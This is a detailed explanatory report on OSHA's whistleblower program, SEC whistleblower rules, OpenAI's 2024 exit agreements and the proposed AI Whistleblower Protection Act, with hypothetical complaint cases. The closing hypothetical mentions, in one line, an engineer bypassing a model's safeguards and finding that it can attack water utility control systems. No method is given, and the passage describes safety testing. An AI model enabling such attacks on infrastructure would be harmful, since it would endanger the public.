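# OSHA's Whistleblower Protection Program and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

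## How OSHA came to handle whistleblower complaints, and how a complaint proceeds

The Whistleblower Protection Program of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an agency of the US Department of Labor, investigates complaints from workers who say an employer punished them for reporting wrongdoing. The program began with workplace safety in 1970 and now covers 25 federal statutes, on subjects ranging from nuclear power to tax fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would send complaints from AI workers to the same department and through much the same steps.

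The program deals with retaliation, meaning firing, demotion, threats or other harm to a worker because of a report that the law protects. It does not deal with the danger the worker reported. OSHA's *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022) gives the example of a roofer whose employer suspends her for telling OSHA about a lack of fall protection. Her whistleblower complaint covers the suspension, while OSHA's safety inspectors handle the lack of fall protection. In other industries, a different agency handles the underlying problem, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for securities fraud. OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection* describes the investigators who handle retaliation complaints as "neutral fact finders" who work for neither side.

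### Twenty-five statutes and no general law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private-sector employees. Federal civil servants come closer to having one, because they can go to the Office of Special Counsel if they face retaliation for reporting a breach of any law, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A private-sector employee has to find a statute that covers the industry or the offense. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) sorts the 25 statutes by sector: eight environmental and nuclear laws, seven on transportation, five on finance and tax, three on consumer products (including food and cars), one on health insurance, and one, Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, on workplace safety in general.

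Most of these statutes require only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred, so they protect workers who turn out to be wrong about the facts. But the program does not protect a worker who reports a serious danger that none of the 25 statutes covers, however careful the worker was.

Congress enacted the first of these provisions, Section 11(c), in 1970 and put similar clauses into the environmental and nuclear laws of the following decade. According to J. J. Keller's compliance guide *whistleblower protection laws*, the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division handled complaints under those later laws until OSHA took over in February 1997. The statutes don't have to mention OSHA. They typically name the Secretary of Labor, who decides which office handles complaints.

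The list then grew quickly, often after a scandal or an accident. The aviation law AIR21, enacted on April 5, 2000, at first covered airlines and their contractors (OSHA, 2003). Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers in December 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. By October 2004 an OSHA web page listed 14 statutes. The financial crisis led to a clause for workers in consumer finance in 2010, and Congress passed one for the food industry that December. Clauses covering car manufacturing followed in 2012, tax in 2019, criminal antitrust in December 2020 and money laundering a few days later. The count was still 25 in July 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *National Whistleblower Day Highlights Worker Protections Against Retaliation* (2026). Section 11(c), the oldest clause,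 still accounted for 2,309 of the 3,243 cases that OSHA docketed in fiscal year 2023.

Until 2012 the program was part of OSHA's enforcement directorate. In August 2011, after a Government Accountability Office report and an internal review, OSHA announced that it would move the program out. On March 1, 2012, the whistleblower office began reporting directly to the head of OSHA, David Michaels, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA Whistleblower Protection Program moved to Office of the Assistant Secretary*. It also got its own line in the budget. The office had become the Directorate of Whistleblower Protection Programs by April 2013, when OSHA used that name in a revision of its *Whistleblower Statutes Desk Aid* (2013). The directorate writes policy and procedural rules, audits investigations, keeps the statistics, reviews certain dismissals and helps the department comment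 on proposed whistleblower laws. The investigators work in OSHA's regional offices.

### Section 11(c): only the government can sue

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act) gives a worker 30 days after the retaliation to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The Secretary investigates and must tell the worker the result within 90 days. If the Secretary determines that the employer broke the law, the Secretary sues in federal district court, where a judge can order the employer to rehire the worker with back pay.

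The clause gives the worker no right to sue. In practice the Labor Department's lawyers decide which cases merit litigation, and they need the Justice Department's approval before they file. If OSHA dismisses a complaint, the worker can ask the directorate in Washington for a review within 15 days of receiving the dismissal letter, according to an OSHA fact sheet. If the directorate agrees with the dismissal, the federal complaint ends without a judge hearing it. Only two other statutes on OSHA's list work this way, one on asbestos in schools and one on shipping containers.

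### The AIR21 procedure

The other 22 statutes give the worker a hearing inside the Labor Department. Many of them are modeled on the procedure in AIR21, at 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), which OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* reproduces in full.

The worker has 90 days from the retaliation to file a complaint. The department then notifies the employer and the FAA in writing of the allegations and the evidence behind them. The employer may send a written response and meet with the investigator to present witness statements.

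OSHA screens a complaint before investigating it. The worker must make an initial (*prima facie*) showing of four elements: a report the statute protects, an employer who knew or suspected that the worker made it, a harm such as a firing, and a connection between the report and the harm. Without that showing, OSHA must dismiss the complaint. The employer can also stop the investigation at this stage, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

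OSHA next has to decide whether there is "reasonable cause to believe" that retaliation occurred. This is a lower bar than the worker will face at a hearing, since the investigator need not resolve every conflict between witnesses. The statute gives OSHA 60 days from receipt of the complaint to complete all of this, but provides little means of enforcing the limit beyond a general clause that lets people ask a court to order officials to carry out a neglected duty. After day 60, however, OSHA allows the worker to ask it to stop investigating and issue findings on whatever evidence it has, so that the case can move on to a judge.

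If OSHA finds reasonable cause (a merit finding), it issues a preliminary order requiring the employer to end the violation, reinstate the worker with back pay and pay compensatory damages. Either side then has 30 days to object and request a hearing. An objection suspends the rest of the order but not the reinstatement, so in principle the worker can return to work while the employer contests the case. If neither side requests a hearing in that time, the order becomes final and no court can review it.

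An administrative law judge, who works for the Labor Department but not for OSHA, hears the evidence from the beginning. The losing side can petition the Administrative Review Board, which issues decisions on the Secretary's behalf and can decline to take a case. The Secretary may review the board's decisions. A final order is due within 120 days of the end of the hearing. The losing side then has 60 days to appeal to the federal court of appeals, and the order stays in effect during the appeal unless the court suspends it. A worker who wins can recover legal costs, but one who files a frivolous complaint may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's attorney's fees.

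### Who has to prove what

Under AIR21, the employer's burden of proof is much heavier than the worker's. The worker must show that the protected report "was a contributing factor in the unfavorable personnel action". At a hearing, this means showing that the report more likely than not played some part, even if the employer also had other reasons. If the worker succeeds, the employer can avoid liability only by demonstrating, "by clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. That standard is much stricter than more likely than not, but less strict than the standard for criminal convictions.

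Section 11(c) is much harder on the worker, who must show that the firing would not have happened but for the report. Both laws therefore come around to the same question, whether the employer would have fired this person anyway. Section 11(c) leaves the worker to answer it. Under AIR21 the employer has to, and at the higher standard. (Six environmental statutes use a test in between, under which the report must have been a "motivating factor".)

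Sarbanes-Oxley uses AIR21's burdens of proof, and the Supreme Court considered them in a Sarbanes-Oxley case brought by Trevor Murray. Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told a supervisor that two people on the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS fired him about a month after the second conversation. Murray won $903,300 at trial, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent".

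In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, decided on February 8, 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a whistleblower must prove that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision but need not prove any kind of animus. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen to address employers' motives by shifting the burden of proof, and that a separate requirement to prove hostility would defeat that method. A manager who feels no ill will toward a whistleblower can therefore still break the law by firing him only because the report made him awkward to work with. UBS had warned that innocent employers would be held liable, but the Court answered that an innocent employer can prove it would have fired the same person without the report.

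The justices did not say how much a report must contribute to a firing. The Second Circuit took up that question in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* on February 10, 2025, and vacated the verdict again, with one judge dissenting. The trial judge had described a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire. The majority held that the report must actually cause the firing or help cause it. They pointed out that a company that consults a lawyer about the risk of a lawsuit before firing a whistleblower has let the report affect the firing, even if the report was no part of the reason for it.

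Murray petitioned the Supreme Court a second time. His petition, *Murray v UBS Securities* (2025), claimed that eight circuits use the broader definition. The Second Circuit's majority had already replied that none of the cases Murray cited dealt with the wording of a jury instruction and that only three concerned Sarbanes-Oxley. The Court declined the case on November 24, 2025, as SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* records, so the meaning of "contributing factor" still depends somewhat on where the worker sues. The decisions that use the broader wording include one from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where most of the large American AI companies are based. In most firings the two definitions probably lead to the same verdict, but they can lead to different ones when the employer had a good independent reason to fire the worker and the worker's report was at most a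 minor factor.

### The kick-out

Under AIR21, a worker can reach a court only after the department issues its final order, however long the investigator or the judge takes. Sarbanes-Oxley kept the AIR21 procedure but added an exception, now known as the kick-out. Under the text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, a worker who is still waiting for the department's final decision 180 days after filing can take the case to federal district court, unless the worker's own bad faith caused the delay. The court considers the case from the beginning, under the same burdens of proof, and either side can have a jury. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)*, a digest for the department's judges, noted that this made the act different from every other whistleblower law the department then administered.

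Fifteen of the 25 statutes now have a kick-out provision, which lets a complainant take the case to federal court if the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within a set period. That period is 180 days in four of the statutes, 210 in ten and 365 in the Energy Reorganization Act, the nuclear law. The ten statutes without a kick-out include Section 11(c), AIR21 and the six environmental statutes with the motivating-factor test.

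The department can miss the 180-day date even if it meets every deadline in AIR21. The statute allows 60 days to investigate, 30 to object and 120 to issue an order after the hearing, which adds up to 210 days before counting the hearing itself. A worker in a contested case can therefore expect to have the choice.

The right would be of little use to an employee whose contract required private arbitration of every dispute. Sarbanes-Oxley's anti-waiver clause therefore prevents any agreement or condition of employment from removing the rights the act gives whistleblowers. An arbitration agreement signed before the dispute arose does not bind the worker in a case under the act.

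### One complaint, from the firing to day 181

In a hypothetical example, Helen Pruitt is an accountant at a publicly traded software company. On February 9, 2026, she tells the finance director that the company is booking revenue from contracts nobody has signed. On March 2, the company fires her and calls it a layoff.

She reported what she reasonably believes is fraud on shareholders, so Sarbanes-Oxley applies and she has 180 days to file, until August 29. She files on April 2. If she had reported a blocked fire exit instead, only Section 11(c) would have applied, and its 30-day deadline would have passed on April 1.

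An investigator interviews her and finds all four elements in her account, including a gap of just three weeks between the report and the firing. OSHA notifies the company on April 16. The company has 20 days to respond, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Retaliation Claims Roadmap*. On May 6 it sends a statement that it had planned the layoff in January, before she reported anything.

Day 60 is June 1, and OSHA has not finished. Pruitt could now ask it to issue findings on the evidence so far. She waits because the investigator has not yet obtained the January plan, which she suspects does not exist.

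On July 20 OSHA dismisses her complaint. If it had found merit, the company would have had to reinstate her even while it objected. She has until August 19 to ask for a hearing. This deadline matters most because if she misses it, the dismissal becomes the department's final decision, and she loses both the hearing and the kick-out. She objects on August 17, and a judge schedules the hearing for January 2027.

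September 29 is day 180. There is still no final decision on Wednesday, September 30, so Pruitt can take her case to district court.

If she stays with the Labor Department, her hearing is less than four months away, before a judge who hears cases of this kind, and her legal bill will probably be smaller. If she moves to federal court, she gets a jury and a court outside the department that has already ruled against her, but she starts over against a company that can afford to litigate for years. Murray lost his job in early 2012 and sued in 2014, and he still had no final judgment when the Supreme Court declined to review his case in November 2025.

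She can wait past that Wednesday to choose, because she can still go to district court until the U.S. Department of Labor issues its final decision. After that, she can go only to the court of appeals, a federal judge held in a case summarized in a department digest.

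## OSHA's record since 2009, and the SEC's award program

OSHA's whistleblower investigations took an average of 150 days in fiscal 2009 and 279 days by early 2020. Helen Pruitt's hypothetical complaint, which OSHA dismissed after 109 days, moved faster than either average. Between 2009 and 2020, federal auditors published at least six reports on why the work was slow and what investigators were leaving out.

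### The audits of 2009 and 2010

*Whistleblower Protection Program* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that GAO could not rely on the program's records. GAO staff analyzed the roughly 1,800 complaints OSHA closed in fiscal 2007, read case files in five of OSHA's ten regions and surveyed every investigator (86% replied). In one region, none of the closing dates in the database matched the paperwork. OSHA's data showed 21% of complaints ending in the worker's favor, but the figure fell to 19% after GAO checked the settlement documents. The regions also screened complaints by different standards. One region investigated 163 complaints and screened out 222, while another investigated 73 and screened out two.

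GAO did not assess the quality of the investigations, but its survey gave some cause for worry. Between a third and a half of the investigators who answered had received no specific training on Sarbanes-Oxley or AIR21, which OSHA considered two of its most complex statutes.

According to GAO, five of the eight recommendations led to changes, including a database field for screened-out complaints. OSHA had questioned the need for a recommendation about finishing regional audits on time, and it did not set the interim deadlines GAO wanted. It also did not set minimum standards for investigators' equipment.

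GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (August 2010) followed up on training and oversight. OSHA had created two mandatory two-week courses but had not made sure that investigators attended them, and the program's national office lacked access to case files and accurate data. OSHA agreed with two of the five recommendations, said it was already working on the other three, and objected to some of the findings. It eventually carried out four, which gave the program its own budget line and directorate. The fifth called for performance measures, and the Labor Department added two to its strategic plan in 2014 but set no baseline or target for either.

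*Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program* (2010), by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General (OIG), tested individual investigations against OSHA's manual, which neither GAO report did. The auditors randomly sampled 159 cases from four regions, out of the 1,568 that ended in dismissal, withdrawal or settlement under Section 11(c), Sarbanes-Oxley or the trucking law in the year to October 31, 2009. They checked for eight steps that a program official agreed were essential, and estimated that 80% of investigations had missed at least one (90% confidence interval, 72% to 87%).

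Some of the missing steps were basic. In 23% of the cases where the step applied, the file had no evidence that anyone had formally interviewed the worker. In 37%, there was no evidence that the investigator had tried to reach all the relevant witnesses the worker named, and in 38%, there was no evidence that the worker had an adequate chance to answer the employer's defense. OSHA officials said that face-to-face or on-site work, the most debatable of the eight steps, was not always feasible, but the failure rate was still 74% when that step was excluded.

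The Inspector General blamed poor supervision and badly distributed work, among other things. None of the 39 supervisors in the four regions had completed both courses that OSHA required of investigators. OSHA's information suggested that an investigator could handle six to eight open cases, but the average in the Denver region was 35. When OSHA got money for 25 more investigators, it allotted three to Denver and four to the Dallas region, where the average was six cases. OSHA agreed with all the Inspector General's recommendations.

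### The audits of 2015 and 2020

Five years later the results looked far better. For its 2015 report, *OSHA Needs to Continue to Strengthen Its Whistleblower Protection Programs*, the Department of Labor OIG sampled 132 complaints from October 2012 to March 2014 and found that OSHA had missed an essential step in 24, or 18%. OSHA accepted the recommendations but disputed the estimate of incomplete investigations.

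The drop from 80% to 18% probably overstates the improvement. The second audit used a different list of seven steps, which left out face-to-face work. Many of the sampled complaints also seem to have ended early, since contacting the employer was a relevant step in only 60 of the 132. Investigators fell short in seven (21%) of the 33 complaints that required finding and contacting witnesses. Investigations were also no faster, and 72% ran past the statutory deadline.

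Department of Labor OIG's *COVID-19* (2020) found that the pandemic brought a 30% rise in complaints, to 4,101, in February to May 2020 compared with the same months of 2019, while the program's staff fell from 126 to 120. The three investigators and one supervisor interviewed for the report thought an investigator should carry at most 20 open cases, and reported actual loads of 19 to 45. OSHA agreed to fill five vacancies, consider extending a faster screening method it was testing in the New York region, and spread the work more evenly. Department of Labor OIG records all three recommendations as closed.

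The worst results came from OSHA's San Francisco-based Region IX, which includes California. A former investigator there had alleged widespread failure to protect complainants, and the Office of Special Counsel passed the allegations to the Secretary of Labor. Department of Labor OIG's *Region IX Whistleblower Protection Program Complaints Were Not Complete or Timely* (2020) examined a sample of complaints from October 2010 to September 2018. The auditors found that 96% of the sampled cases had missed at least one essential step, and 88% had overrun the statutory deadline, by an average of 634 days. They attributed these failures partly to caseloads about double the national average, and found no misconduct or gross mismanagement. The region was still stretched in the spring of 2020, when its five investigators received an average of 94 new complaints each in four months, the most in the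 country.

OSHA agreed with the four recommendations, and the Department of Labor OIG still listed all four as open in December 2020. One was to update the investigations manual by the end of fiscal 2021. OSHA issued the updated version in 2022.

The Region IX report appears to be the last full audit of the program. The Department of Labor OIG's (2026) list of open recommendations includes no audit of the program issued since May 2025, though it might omit an audit whose recommendations OSHA had already settled. If none has been issued, nobody outside OSHA has checked a sample of its whistleblower files since 2020.

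### How complaints end

As of May 2026, the latest year on OSHA's statistics page was fiscal 2023. OSHA reported the following outcomes for that year. "Settled" combines two categories that OSHA lists separately.

| Outcome | All statutes | Section 11(c) | Sarbanes-Oxley | AIR21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merit finding | 23 (0.6%) | 12 (0.4%) | 2 (1.8%) | 2 (3.0%) |
| Settled | 868 (23.8%) | 675 (25.1%) | 17 (14.9%) | 9 (13.6%) |
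| Dismissed | 2,154 (59.0%) | 1,550 (57.7%) | 73 (64.0%) | 43 (65.2%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15.4%) | 451 (16.8%) | 10 (8.8%) | 12 (18.2%) |
| Kicked out | 42 (1.2%) | 0 | 12 (10.5%) | 0 |
| Total | 3,649 | 2,688 | 114 | 66 |

Most of the cases fall under Section 11(c), so the overall rates are a poor guide to the laws that the AI bill resembles. A single year has too few Sarbanes-Oxley and AIR21 cases to give reliable rates, but the rates for fiscal 2018 to 2023 are similar. OSHA found merit in 9 of 803 Sarbanes-Oxley cases (1.1%) and 13 of 484 AIR21 cases (2.7%). Including settlements, about 20% of cases under each law ended in the worker's favor, compared with 27% under Section 11(c). The heavier burden of proof that AIR21 puts on employers has not produced a higher success rate for workers at this stage.

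Workers with Sarbanes-Oxley complaints moved their cases from OSHA to federal district court 89 times in those six years, or in 11% of cases. The share who end up in court is probably higher, because OSHA's table would presumably count a worker like Pruitt, who objects to a dismissal and moves to district court later, under "dismissed".

Merit rates this low don't by themselves show that OSHA investigates poorly, though critics have drawn that conclusion. *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program*, by the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), attributed the 2% rate reported in the 2010 audit to poor investigations. But many of the strongest claims never reach a written finding, because an employer who sees that the evidence favors the worker has a strong reason to settle first. OSHA reasonably counts those settlements as positive outcomes. Weak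 claims are also common, because a worker can file without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer, and someone who has just lost a job may sincerely suspect retaliation where there was none.

Appeals to the department's judges provide a partial check on OSHA's dismissals. GAO found that the judges closed 207 appeals in fiscal 2007 and that 71 of them, about a third, ended in a settlement or a decision for the worker.

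Settlements can also be poor results for workers. In the cases behind the 2010 audit, Section 11(c) payments averaged $4,800 and Sarbanes-Oxley payments averaged $265,000. Only 41 of 1,602 workers got their jobs back through a settlement.

Neither GAO's 2009 audit nor the Inspector General's 2010 audit assessed whether OSHA's decisions were correct. An investigator who never calls the worker's witnesses will dismiss some good claims along with the bad ones, and outcome statistics don't show which dismissals were wrong. Skipped investigative steps are therefore much better evidence against the program than its merit rate.

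### Staff, money and the plan to split the program

The program has shrunk since 2023. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* puts the program's staff at 145 in fiscal 2023 and 114 in fiscal 2026. (For fiscal 2025, it gives 141 in one table and 114 in another.) Funding fell from $26 million in fiscal 2025 to $22.5 million in fiscal 2026.

In fiscal 2025, OSHA docketed 3,352 complaints, completed 3,245 investigations and set up two special teams for its oldest cases. The average age of a pending case fell from 187 days to 151. That figure measures how long open cases have been waiting, so it is not comparable with the 279 days OSHA took to close a case in 2020.

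OSHA expects to complete only 2,574 cases in fiscal 2026, about a fifth fewer. If new cases keep arriving at the 2025 rate, about 780 more would be open at the end of the year than at the start, which seems inconsistent with OSHA's target of cutting the backlog by 2.5%. The forecast may also be optimistic. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2025), OSHA gave the same number when it was requesting $25 million, $2.5 million more than it received.

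The administration proposes to split the program in fiscal 2027. OSHA would keep Section 11(c), with 76 staff and $16.7 million. The other 24 statutes and 38 staff would go to a new Office of Civil Rights elsewhere in the Labor Department. OSHA argues that these statutes have significantly slowed its work on Section 11(c). In its budget, the White House describes the new office as taking on "most whistleblower functions". The office would take on 24 of the 25 statutes, but these account for only about 30% of OSHA's whistleblower complaints.

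The new office may have enough staff. At fiscal 2023 volumes, its 38 staff would each have about 25 cases to complete a year, compared with 35 for those who stayed at OSHA, although cases under Sarbanes-Oxley and similar laws tend to be more complex. It is less clear how the office would work. It would also enforce civil rights laws and some rules for federal contractors, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The firm notes that the department has not explained who would investigate a complaint that falls under both the OSH Act and another statute. In 2010, PEER wanted the program moved out of OSHA, but into its own bureau.

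Bloomberg Government's *Trump Doubles Down on Labor Department Budget Cuts for 2027* (2026) reported in April that Congress had refused cuts for fiscal 2026 similar to those the administration proposed for 2027. ISHN's *Trump administration again proposes deep OSHA budget cuts* credits the Senate with averting most of OSHA's cuts. Congress gave OSHA as a whole $47 million more than the administration requested, but gave the whistleblower program $2.5 million less.

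It is unclear whether Congress has acted on the 2027 transfer. Its consent may matter less than usual because the choice of office is mostly up to the Secretary. If the transfer goes ahead, complaints under a new AI law would probably go to the Office of Civil Rights too, because they would not fall under the OSH Act.

### The SEC pays for information

The Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program pays people for information, even if they never suffered retaliation or worked for the company. OSHA's program tries to undo the harm an employer has done to a worker, and does not pay for information.

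Congress created the SEC's award program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information about a securities violation can earn an award if the information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The SEC must then pay between 10% and 30% of the money collected. If Pruitt's information led the SEC to collect $8 million from her old employer, she would receive between $800,000 and $2.4 million, regardless of the outcome of her OSHA complaint. She could stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer, and would have to identify herself to the SEC only before it paid her.

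The SEC says it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by the end of September 2024, including $279 million to one person in 2023. Most informants receive nothing. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and granted awards to 47 people.

The SEC also polices contracts that could keep people from coming forward. Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits anyone from impeding a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act before a company has silenced anyone. It brought its first case under the rule in April 2015 against the contractor KBR, which had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's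 approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had kept from contacting its staff.

The rule also applies to private companies. Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 in September 2023 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. It would not help an employee who wanted to warn another agency about a dangerous product, unless the company had also misled investors about it.

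Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation is more favorable to workers than Sarbanes-Oxley's. A worker can go straight to federal court, usually has at least six years to sue, and can recover double back pay. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, sued under Dodd-Frank after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers and the company fired him. He had not reported them to the SEC, and he had missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint to the Labor Department.

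In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, decided on February 21, 2018, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Somers. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, and the Court held that this definition also applies to the ban on retaliation. Pruitt would also lose a Dodd-Frank retaliation claim, because she had told only her finance director when the company fired her. Going to the SEC afterward would not bring that firing under Dodd-Frank. Her remedy is still Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects internal reports.

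## OpenAI's exit agreements and the bill that followed, 2024 to May 2025

In 2024, staff of OpenAI, the privately held company behind ChatGPT, took complaints about their contracts to the press, the SEC and Congress. Some of those complaints fell under the SEC's rules. But many staff were also worried about the dangers of the technology, and none of the 25 statutes that OSHA enforces deals with AI.

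### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers.

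Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized on May 18. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* quotes an internal message in which another executive said the provision had been in place since 2019. Vox then obtained documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that contained the equity terms. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took them as a sign that Altman did know, though his signature does not prove that he had read the clause. OpenAI voided the non-disparagement and equity provisions in May.

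Thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on June 4. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names, TIME reported. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts to block criticism about risks and to stop punishing critics by interfering with their vested pay. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

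In a July 1 complaint letter to the SEC, one or more anonymous whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's contracts had required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*. The SEC had already fined companies under Rule 21F-17 for similar terms.

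Grassley, whose office had received a copy of the letter, wrote to Altman on August 1. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked since 2023 for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced (Grassley, 2024). The second question tested the whistleblowers' main allegation, since employees would have little reason to ask permission unless they thought their contracts required it.

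OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency and that it had updated its documents, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). Grassley's spokesperson said the company had not yet handed over the agreements his staff requested in July.

### What the law already covered

Grassley's letter also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of a new model, GPT-4o, into a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. According to the *Post*, the rush undermined a safety pledge the company had made to the White House in 2023. But the pledge was voluntary, so an employee who reported the rush to a regulator would have struggled to find a statute that protected the report.

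Sarbanes-Oxley protects AI staff at publicly traded companies who report securities fraud or a breach of SEC rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes. The act should therefore cover American staff of Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so the act did not cover its employees in most circumstances. Rule 21F-17 applied to OpenAI, but only for reports to the SEC.

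The most important protection for these workers was California Labor Code section 1102.5, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by the legal research group LawAI. The statute protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law to the government or inside the company, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

Some other workers did have that protection. Federal law covers railroad employees who report hazardous conditions, and an Illinois statute covers any employee who in good faith reports a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety. An AI engineer fired in California for reporting such a danger depended on a judge finding the firing contrary to public policy, which is hard to predict.

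Employees who disclosed trade secrets also had limited protection. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who gave a regulator confidential test results about a danger that broke no law could not count on this immunity.

### Grassley's earlier laws

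Grassley wrote the whistleblower clause in Sarbanes-Oxley with Senator Patrick Leahy. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), the two later complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress added subsidiaries to the clause in 2010. Grassley and Leahy also sponsored the 2020 law that protects workers who report criminal antitrust violations. OSHA handles complaints under both laws, and both let workers take their case to federal court if the Labor Department hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days.

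The AI bill takes the same route, but its wording comes mostly from the anti-money-laundering law in Title 31 of the U.S. Code. It copies that law's kick-out provision, time limits and remedies almost word for word. It leaves out the law's award program, which resembles the SEC's. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out that Congress usually offers awards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI.

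### What the bill protects

Grassley introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025. Its sponsors said restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging AI workers from going to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, which includes private subsidiaries and businesses that only use AI, such as a hospital with a diagnostic model. Outside safety testers have less protection. If a lab lets a testing organization examine its model, the bill bars the organization from punishing its own employee for reporting a problem, but the lab is not her employer and could cut off her access.

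The bill protects two kinds of report:

- **An AI security vulnerability** is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI at or beyond the state of the art.
- **An AI violation** is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

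The bill requires only that workers reasonably believe what they report, as do most of the statutes OSHA enforces. OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) interprets similar wording in that law to mean that the worker must actually hold the belief and that a reasonable person with the same training and experience could share it. If the bill is read the same way, an engineer's belief would have to seem reasonable to engineers with similar training and experience.

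The worker can report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, the worker can report to a supervisor or anyone the worker reasonably believes has the authority to deal with the problem. The bill does not protect reports to the press or the public, so it would not have covered the "Right to Warn" letter itself.

Complaints go to the Secretary of Labor and follow the AIR21 procedure. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, the worker can take the case to federal court and seek a jury trial. A worker who wins gets reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs. The bill also bars agreements that waive these rights, including arbitration agreements.

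### An engineer who warns Congress

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a company that releases a weakly safeguarded model capable of devastating cyberattacks and publicly misrepresents its safety tests. The false statements might well break some law, so a case in which the company didn't lie would be a better test of the bill.

Carol Nyberg, a hypothetical security engineer at a private AI company in San Francisco, finds that its new model can break into the control systems of water utilities. She gets around the model's safeguards in an afternoon. She tells the head of safety, who changes nothing, and the company releases the model. No law forbids the release. Nyberg sends her results to a Senate committee, and two weeks later the company fires her.

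In May 2025 she would probably have had no statute to rely on. The bill would cover her report because it described a specific danger and a poor response to it, and a Senate committee is a permitted recipient. The short gap between her report and her firing would be evidence that the report contributed to the firing. The company would then have to prove that it would have fired her anyway.

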